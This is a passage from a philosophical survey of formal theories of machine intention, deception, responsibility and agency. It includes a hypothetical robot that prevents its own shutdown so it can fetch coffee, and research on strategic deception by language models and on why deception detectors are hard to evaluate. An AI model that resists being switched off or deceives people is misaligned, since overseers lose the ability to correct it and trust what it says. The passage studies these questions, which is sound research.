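The controller intends to warm the room, because "off" would be better if the room were going to be warm anyway. It doesn't intend the noise, because "on" would still be better if the fan were going to whir anyway. "Off" would also be better if both were guaranteed, but the warm room is enough by itself, so the minimality condition excludes the noise. There is no such distinction in stit, because a heater that is on sees to both the warmth and the noise.

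The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

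Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her.

The choice of variables can matter even more. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five other people. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the bystander intends only the collision, but if one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death too. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore choose different models to support opposite conclusions about whether the bystander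 intended the death.

### Intending an outcome on a particular occasion

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can pick out the wrong outcome as the intended one. Their example is a recommender that shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends to bring about only this outcome, because it is the best possible one, and not the viewing that it does cause.

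Ward and colleagues' own definition refers to *settings*. A setting fixes everything that the agent's policy doesn't determine, such as the user's tastes and whether the user dozes off. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

- The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with a set of settings, and the settings paired with this outcome include *e*. This allows for several reasons, and for different aims on different occasions.
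- If those outcomes were certain to occur in those settings, some alternative policy would have at least as high an expected utility as π has now.
- No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. This excludes side effects and luck.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. For example, a heater doesn't intentionally warm a room on days when the sun warms it whatever the heater does, since guaranteeing warmth on those days changes nothing. Necessary means also count as intended, so if a robot can fetch coffee only by stopping people from switching it off, it stops them intentionally.

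The definition covers only *direct* intent, where the agent wants the outcome as an end or a means. If someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it, the passengers' deaths are an almost certain side effect, which lawyers may treat as *indirectly* intended murder. Under this definition the bomber doesn't intend the deaths, so a court that relied on it would sometimes acquit people the law now convicts.

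### Testing for intention

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the system's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, based on Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent adapts when the effects of its actions change. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome, subject to the same minimality conditions. The two versions agree if the system always adopts the best policy for its circumstances and prefers its usual policy to the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

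The test distinguishes between two programs trained on the video game CoinRun. One was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. The other program, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was moved, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

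Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help.

The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive, a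 version that mentioned C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it would have helped to separate the two effects.

These demonstrations are also less strict than the definition, since Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of the output as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it switches off if something else has already warmed it.

### Deception with and without intent

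*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises Ward and colleagues' earlier definition of deception, which combines intention with a behavioural account of belief. On this account, a system believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. System *S* deceives *T* about φ if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* falsely believes φ, and *S* does not believe φ.

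Suppose a player signals strength whether it is strong or weak, so that its opponent won't attack. The opponent doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. So when the player is weak, the opponent falsely believes it is strong. The player doesn't share this belief, because it has observed its own weakness and signals strength anyway. By contrast, a controller that displays a false temperature and also acts on it is mistaken rather than deceptive.

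Other definitions leave out intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, requires only that a system's signals lead someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers such broad definitions useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining behaviour. For instance, a language model may repeat a popular misconception just because its training made those words likely. Someone who acts on the misconception comes to the same harm whether or not the model intended to deceive, but the remedy may differ.

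### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

A *deception detector* is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to mislead someone, for instance by examining its activations. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test one, because they can't confidently label a language model's answers as strategically deceptive or honest.

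Strategic deception depends on the target's state of mind. A poker player bluffs because she thinks her opponent will fold, and would play differently if she thought otherwise. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell whether a system is deceiving strategically, researchers have to see what it does when its target's beliefs are different.

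Role-play makes it harder to judge whether a language model is deceiving anyone. In a prompt from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well and described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes false sentences isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked language models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. But being asked may have made the models suspicious when they hadn't been while answering the original prompt.

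Smith and colleagues conclude that a prompt can also change what a language model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the plain statement did change Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but not deceptive under Ward and colleagues' definition. The contrast between the two prompts supports their conclusion, though a system trained to treat plain statements in its instructions as binding might behave the same way.

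An observer normally finds out what a system believes by changing its situation. In a conversation with a language model, the observer can only do this by changing the text, which may alter the model's beliefs, start a role-play or give the model a reason to lie. An observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior by assuming that it wants food and safety, but a language model's goals are in doubt as well as its beliefs.

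Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Language models that deceive in complex ways still tend to write out the plan in their reasoning, so these cases can be labelled as deception with fair confidence. But a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that a model doesn't write out. Agents that use software tools may provide better evidence, since their actions can contradict what they say. A detector trained on role-play might even work on strategic deception, but nobody could currently confirm that it did.

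### Degrees of responsibility

Some measures of responsibility don't refer to beliefs or goals. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that agent alone could change the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain this with a vote among 11 people. If the result is 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed it, so *k* = 0 and each has degree 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one person's vote could change the result, so each has degree 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

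The measure is useful where Sergot's definitions give no single answer. When the heater is off and the window is open, each controller has degree 1/2, because the outcome would depend on either one if the other had acted differently. If any two robots can hold a door shut, each has degree 1/2 when three are pushing and 1/3 when four are, so adding a fourth robot lowers each robot's degree only gradually.

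Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* also takes account of probabilities and costs. For action *a*, compared with an alternative *a*′, it is

δ × (*N* − extra cost of *a*′) / *N*

Here δ is how much more probable the bad outcome is under *a* than under *a*′, or 0 if it is no more probable. The extra cost is 0 if *a*′ is no more costly than *a*, and a larger *N* gives costs less weight. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. Suppose the window is shut with probability 0.4 and the controller leaves the heater off. Switching it on would have lowered the probability of a cold room from 1 to 0.6, so δ = 0.4. If running the heater costs 0.3 and *N* = 1, the degree is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

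The probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had. A modeller can do the same for a machine, but someone first has to decide what the machine, or its maker, should have known.

### When nobody is responsible

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if it happened and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This definition applies strategic ability, as in ATL, after the event. A *responsibility gap* occurs when something bad happens and nobody is responsible for it, and *diffusion* occurs when more than one agent is responsible.

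In one example, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, but by then the lorry driver could not, so only the uncle was responsible in this sense. A court might well blame the lorry driver for following too closely. The model starts when the light changes, so it can't represent that fault.

In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) uses executive clemency as an example of a responsibility gap. A state board first considers a prisoner's petition, and the governor can grant clemency only if the board recommends it. Shi compares counterfactual responsibility with responsibility for *seeing to* an outcome, which an agent has if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the choice that ruled out every alternative.

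| What happens | Result | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the board refuses | prison | nobody | board |
| the board recommends, the governor refuses | prison | governor | governor |
| the board recommends, the governor grants | release | board and governor | nobody |

If the board refuses, it is not counterfactually responsible, because the governor might have refused anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because the governor never had a choice. The same responsibility gap can arise with the heater and the window, since a warm room also needs both.

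Even the two notions together don't cover every case. Suppose a clerk first sends the petition to one of two boards, and that board refuses. The board couldn't have guaranteed a release, and it couldn't have guaranteed from the start that the prisoner would stay in prison, since the clerk might have chosen the other board. The clerk and the governor aren't responsible either, so no one is responsible for the imprisonment. But the board is counterfactually responsible for this gap. If it had recommended clemency, either the prisoner would have gone free or the governor would have been responsible for keeping him in prison. Shi proves that such gaps always disappear at a high enough order of responsibility.

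Changing the order of decisions can sometimes remove a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine that Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. If they choose independently and all turn up in different colours, no one is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible. If she chooses first, Bob and Charles are both responsible, because either could have copied her.

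Designers can quickly check a small procedure for gaps if they write out the whole decision tree. Jiang and Naumov show that when a procedure is given as a compact logical formula, checking for gaps is Π₃-complete and checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. Both classes are at least as hard as NP, so fast general methods are unlikely.

### Knowledge and the guilty mind

For many crimes, the law requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, as well as a harmful act. Broersen's version of stit has a knowledge operator, so its formulas can distinguish an agent that sees to a death from one that knows it is seeing to a death.

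*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds beliefs as well. In its example, a mistake in a hospital chart hides the fact that a patient has just eaten. The anaesthetist gives a drug that is deadly on a full stomach, and the patient dies. She caused the death, but she didn't know she was doing so. Given her beliefs, giving the drug had the highest expected utility, so in that sense she did what she ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen find it natural not to hold her culpable.

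This excuse works only if her belief was justified. The logic represents the belief as a probability of 1, but a careless anaesthetist who never looked at the chart could be just as certain, so whether the belief was reasonable is a separate judgement.

The knowledge operator is also easy to satisfy, because it works like external knowledge. If a heater controller's state records that the heater is on, the controller counts as *knowingly* making the fan whir. This would not be a guilty mind, even if the noise were illegal.

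### Legal and moral conclusions

If the model is accurate, some practical conclusions require only its formal result and an ordinary rule. Where the law makes owners liable for harm that their machines cause, showing that the machine caused the harm may be enough. A designer who finds a responsibility gap can change the order of decisions. A regulator can restrict a system that adapts its behaviour to keep people misinformed, whether or not the system has a mind.

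The definitions can also help assess the people who build a system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' idea to design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. Such an intention most plausibly belongs to the designers.

None of these verdicts implies that a machine deserves punishment or has wronged someone by lying. Those conclusions also require that the machine be an agent of the kind people can properly blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the question of free will and assume that agents always have choices. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, lists agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness as necessary for being a person, and finds the evidence about language models inconclusive. He knew of no test of whether they can reflect on their own aims and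 change them, an ability that seems especially relevant to blame.

Denying this premise can create a new gap. Suppose a program replaces the governor and refuses clemency after the board has recommended it. Under both of Shi's definitions, only the program is responsible. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. But the clemency model does not include the owner or the manufacturer, so someone would have to add them and specify what each could have done.

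## Whether the neutral position can be kept

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can model machines as agents and leave open whether they are agents. Interpretationists think that any machine successfully described as an agent is one, while others think that most machines clearly are not. A court, by contrast, can make owners pay for the harm their machines do without deciding whether the machines are agents.

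Neutrality could fail in the formalism or in how someone interprets it. A formalism is neutral if its definitions and theorems neither assume nor imply that the system is an agent in any deeper sense, and an interpretation is neutral if the person using the formalism takes no position on whether the system is one. A formalism can stay neutral even when its users do not, since an engineer who is sure that thermostats have beliefs can use the same POMDP as a colleague who finds the idea absurd.

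### If prediction is all there is to belief

*Interpretationism* is the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable as having them. In a 2025 statement of the view, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman say that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Dennett wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

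If this is right, a modeller can't show that ascribed beliefs predict a system's behaviour well and then remain agnostic about whether it has them. Smolin and Wilder set the doctrine aside, but if it is right, their measurements show that capable language models have beliefs about kidney disease. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), similarly says that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct.

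Under interpretationism, saying that a language model has beliefs or intentions is a modest claim. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald explain that, on this view, people have beliefs and apples don't, but very simple creatures could have them too, because consciousness and intelligence aren't required. They apply the view to language models that use new names for new things. This behaviour is hard to explain if a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, but it makes sense if the model intends to refer to something. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also connect meaning with intention, but in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) they argue that language models can't plausibly have the right intentions, and so their outputs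 have no literal meaning.

Taken literally, the quoted definition gives some systems too many beliefs. The descriptions of the heater as a host and as a gambler both predict everything it does. By the definition, the heater therefore believes both that its readings report the temperature and that they are words on a gambling machine.

An interpretationist could add that the hypothesis must be simple or natural as well as accurate, or could accept that there is sometimes no fact about which of several beliefs a system has. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson took the possibility of rival interpretations seriously even for people. Either way, the lack of a ranking among attributions is a bigger problem for interpretationists than for neutral modellers, who never claimed that any description was the true one.

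Interpretationists also have to say which system has the beliefs. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein says that he and Lederman treat each conversation with a language model as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set for the model as a whole.

Interpretationism doesn't affect the formalism, because no theorem about POMDPs or transducers uses it as a premise. Someone who accepts interpretationism and has a model that predicts well enough can't interpret that model neutrally. But interpretationism doesn't follow from the models, so a modeller can choose not to accept it without denying that the system has beliefs.

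The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* says there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Taking this view to avoid the dispute isn't neutral either, because a person who thinks thermostats are missing something real will reject it.

### If usefulness is only evidence

Christian List, who defended the mentalistic reading of decision theory with Franz Dietrich, thinks Dennett's criterion makes agency depend too much on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the intentional stance as a test for agency but not as a definition. A driving licence is a good sign that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive. If ascribing agency to an AI system is useful, and especially if we can't explain the system without doing so, this is "at least good evidence" that it really is an agent. He compares this to believing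 in gravity because it explains how things move.

List's larger aim is to say when an AI system would have free will. He requires that it be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and have intentional states that make the difference to what it does. We should attribute these properties to a system only if describing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so.

A chess computer fails the test for agency because, although one can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the best, describing it as a fixed function from each position to the next seems to explain its play equally well. A thermostat fails for the same reason. People pass because social scientists, for instance, can't explain voting without mentioning what voters want. List thinks an AI system would pass too if it were so complex that explaining it without treating it as an agent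 was infeasible in practice.

The second requirement seems to exclude deterministic programs. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. If a language model is described by every number inside it, including its random seed, only one next word may be possible. But if it is described only as believing that a patient is probably healthy and wanting to avoid needless tests, several replies are possible. A stit modeller can similarly defend the heater's alternatives as settings that the hardware accepts. List wants the alternatives to be real choices, so he also relies on the claim that the agent-level description best explains the system.

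The strength of this evidence depends on how often agent descriptions are useful for things that aren't agents. Suppose, for illustration, that such a description is useful for 95% of real agents and 5% of other systems. Finding that it is useful then multiplies the odds of real agency by 19. But language models learn from text written by people, so describing them in terms of beliefs and desires might predict their output well even if they have neither. If agent descriptions were useful for half of the systems that aren't agents, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.9.

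List answers part of this worry by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that having accurate beliefs may be a good way to predict text, so training could produce real beliefs as a by-product. They call the matter largely empirical. List also mentions research that found representations of space and time inside language models, which is a different kind of evidence from successful prediction.

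List's appeal to what is infeasible in practice is less convincing. If researchers found a short mechanical explanation of a language model, the case for its agency would weaken, although the model itself would not have changed. List can accept this, because evidence often changes while the facts stay the same, but someone who *defines* agency by the best available explanation would have to say that the model had stopped being an agent.

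List's argument leaves the formalism neutral but makes it somewhat harder to stay neutral when interpreting it. A modeller who finds that an agent description is clearly the best one should consider real agency more likely than before. She can still suspend judgement if the evidence is weak, but she can't treat it as irrelevant. Even a firm conclusion that a system is an agent would not show that it is conscious or capable of moral responsibility, because List holds that free will in his sense requires neither.

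### Why the behaviour happens

Dretske's objection concerns why a system does what it does. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) describes the puzzle behind it. When someone raises an arm to turn on a computer, there is presumably a complete neurophysiological explanation of why the arm moved, so it is unclear what is left for the person's reasons to explain. Dretske answers that the reasons explain why the brain state came to produce that movement, just as the bird's learning explains why the sight of red pellets makes it peck.

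Dretske requires that a state's meaning help explain the behaviour, not only that a meaningful state cause it. In his example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Anyone who accepts Dretske's requirement should say that a thermostat, which has learned nothing, is not an agent, however well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

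Butlin thinks the requirement is too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to produce the label "panda" when in a state that indicates pandas, and it learned to do so because that state correlates with pandas. It satisfies Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and later success. AlexNet fails this condition because its labels don't affect which picture it sees next. A program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning meets it, because the program comes to prefer moves that raise its score only several steps later.

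Butlin's theory makes agency depend on history. Suppose engineers record everything the game-playing program does, then train a second program to copy it, using only pairs of screens and correct moves. The two programs could have identical policies, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent. He also says that the first remains an agent after its training stops, whereas a frozen policy usually fails Kenton and colleagues' test. And he accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent straight away. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory.

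In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, since their outputs in training don't affect what they see next. That reason doesn't apply to language models also trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

Jonas made a more sweeping objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics had explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, as when a torpedo corrects its course towards a ship. Jonas replied that they had confused *serving* a purpose with *having* one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it. He thought living things have purposes of their own because they must keep acting to exist. A machine exists whether or not it is running, so a thermostat loses nothing when its owner switches it off.

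Even Butlin's game-playing program fails this standard, because nothing is at stake for it in the game. But having a goal may not require needing to survive. A person can care about something unrelated to staying alive, though Jonas could reply that only a living thing can care at all.

Dretske's and Jonas's arguments are objections to equating an as-if agent with an agent, which the neutral formalisms don't do. A policy specifies what a system does after each history, but not how it came to do so or whether anything is at stake for it. Anyone who accepts Dretske's or Jonas's premises must still reject a neutral interpretation, and must disagree with interpretationism about whether a thermostat is an agent.

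### The right answers from a table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block argued that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

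A heater could easily work this way. With two possible readings, there are 2,047 histories of up to ten readings, so a table with 2,047 rows could hold the right setting for each. A table for conversations would be far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion billion of these made sense, the table would need about 10⁷⁶ entries.

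An interpretationist can say that the machine would have beliefs despite its strange construction, or that nobody could ever build it. The second reply is reasonable if the question is what to conclude about real systems, since anything that converses well must have a more compact way of doing it. But this reply makes good behaviour a sign of the right inner process, which is closer to List's position than to interpretationism. List can say that the sign would be misleading here, and that anyone who looked inside the machine would have a reason to discount the sign.

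A system can also have the inner process of an agent without the behaviour of one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act on them. They point out in the 2024 version that a language model could represent the world and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires.

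Block's machine, which looks up its responses in a table, is compatible with a neutral formalism. If the machine behaves exactly like a system that reasons, the same transducer describes both, and a modeller who claims only that is right about both. The case also makes a neutral interpretation easier to defend, because it gives a reason to doubt that predicting a system's behaviour settles whether it has beliefs, though it doesn't show that any actual machine lacks them.

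Outside such perfect cases, the inner process can affect what happens next. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that it matters for AI risk whether language models really are deceptive agents or merely tend to play the role of one. A role-player and a real deceptive agent might behave identically in every test run so far but differently in untested circumstances. A modeller can stay neutral about which description is true, but shouldn't assume that a model fitted to the tests will hold elsewhere.

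### Seven biscuits and the square of seven

The framework of McGregor and colleagues can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49. Philosophers call a difference between beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances *hyperintensional*. Any model that treats a belief as a set of possible worlds or a probability distribution over them has the same limit.

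Behaviour can reveal whether an agent lacks an ability or has a different goal. Suppose a child gives one biscuit each to seven guests, then answers "no" when asked whether the square of the number of biscuits was 49. The natural explanation is that the child can't square seven. A modeller who uses teleo-environments can't give this explanation. If the child's behaviour is deterministic, McGregor and colleagues' theorem guarantees that it is the only optimal behaviour for some goal and environment, such as one in which saying "no" to that question brings success. The resulting model fits the behaviour perfectly, but it represents the child's inability to square seven as the pursuit of a goal.

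A slightly older child might answer "seven" at once, pause before "49", and sometimes say "48". To explain the pause and the mistake, a model has to describe the steps that lead to the answer, and McGregor and colleagues suspect this would take significant additional machinery.

One remedy is to treat beliefs as stored sentences. Language agents combine a language model with a written memory, and *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in that memory. "There are seven biscuits" and "the square of their number is 49" are different sentences, so the agent can have one without the other. But this works only for systems that store sentences, so a modeller who adopts it can no longer treat a metal strip and a neural network alike.

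Researchers could test language models for this by describing one fact in two equivalent ways, one of which takes some calculation to recognise, and checking whether a single hidden number still predicts the answers. Smolin and Wilder varied the wording of the decision but described the unknown fact in essentially one way.

Hyperintensionality does not rule out either kind of neutrality, because a neutral modeller claims only that the system acts as the belief would require. It is a more serious problem for an interpretationist who relies on these models and who would therefore have to say that the child's two beliefs are the same belief.

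### What readers take from the word "belief"

The last, practical objection is that agent vocabulary may lead people to see minds in machines despite any disclaimer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the evidence that people do this very readily. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, attributed understanding and empathy to it. Freire and colleagues think people may react this way even when they know they are talking to a computer.

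Experts, too, may imply the understanding or agency in dispute when they use intentional language about AI systems. Even an ordinary verb like "says" can have this effect. "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT sound like a speaker who means something. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but persists with modern language models. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

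It is hard to find neutral replacements for words that imply agency. In the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker describes the "beliefs" of language models and an audience member objects. The speaker points out that people's beliefs are unstable and vary with how one measures them, then offers to call the models' beliefs "subjective distributions" instead. The audience objects again, because "subjective" implies a person.

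Modellers can reply that a formal model is safer than ordinary talk because its assumptions are explicit. Anyone who claims that a heater is an as-if agent has to specify a theory of rationality and the beliefs and aims that go with it. Readers can then change these assumptions, as they can change the list of devices in Orseau and colleagues' method, and see whether the conclusion changes. Someone who just says that the heater "wants" a warm room leaves the assumptions unstated, so readers can't check them.

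This reply works for people who read the definitions, but most people who hear about a result will not read them. They may also trust the result more because it includes a number. "A probability of 0.77 that the heater is an agent" is a comparison between two lists that a modeller drew up, but it sounds like a measurement of the heater.

The objection doesn't affect the formalism, since renaming an operator changes no theorem. A logician could replace "knows" with "carries the information" throughout the logic of external knowledge, and every proof would still hold. But the objection may weaken the neutral interpretation more than the philosophical arguments do, because a reader can lose neutrality without accepting a premise. Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities and matching each description to the evidence for it. For the heater, one could write that it stays off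 for four steps after a failed attempt, and that this is the best policy for a stated POMDP.
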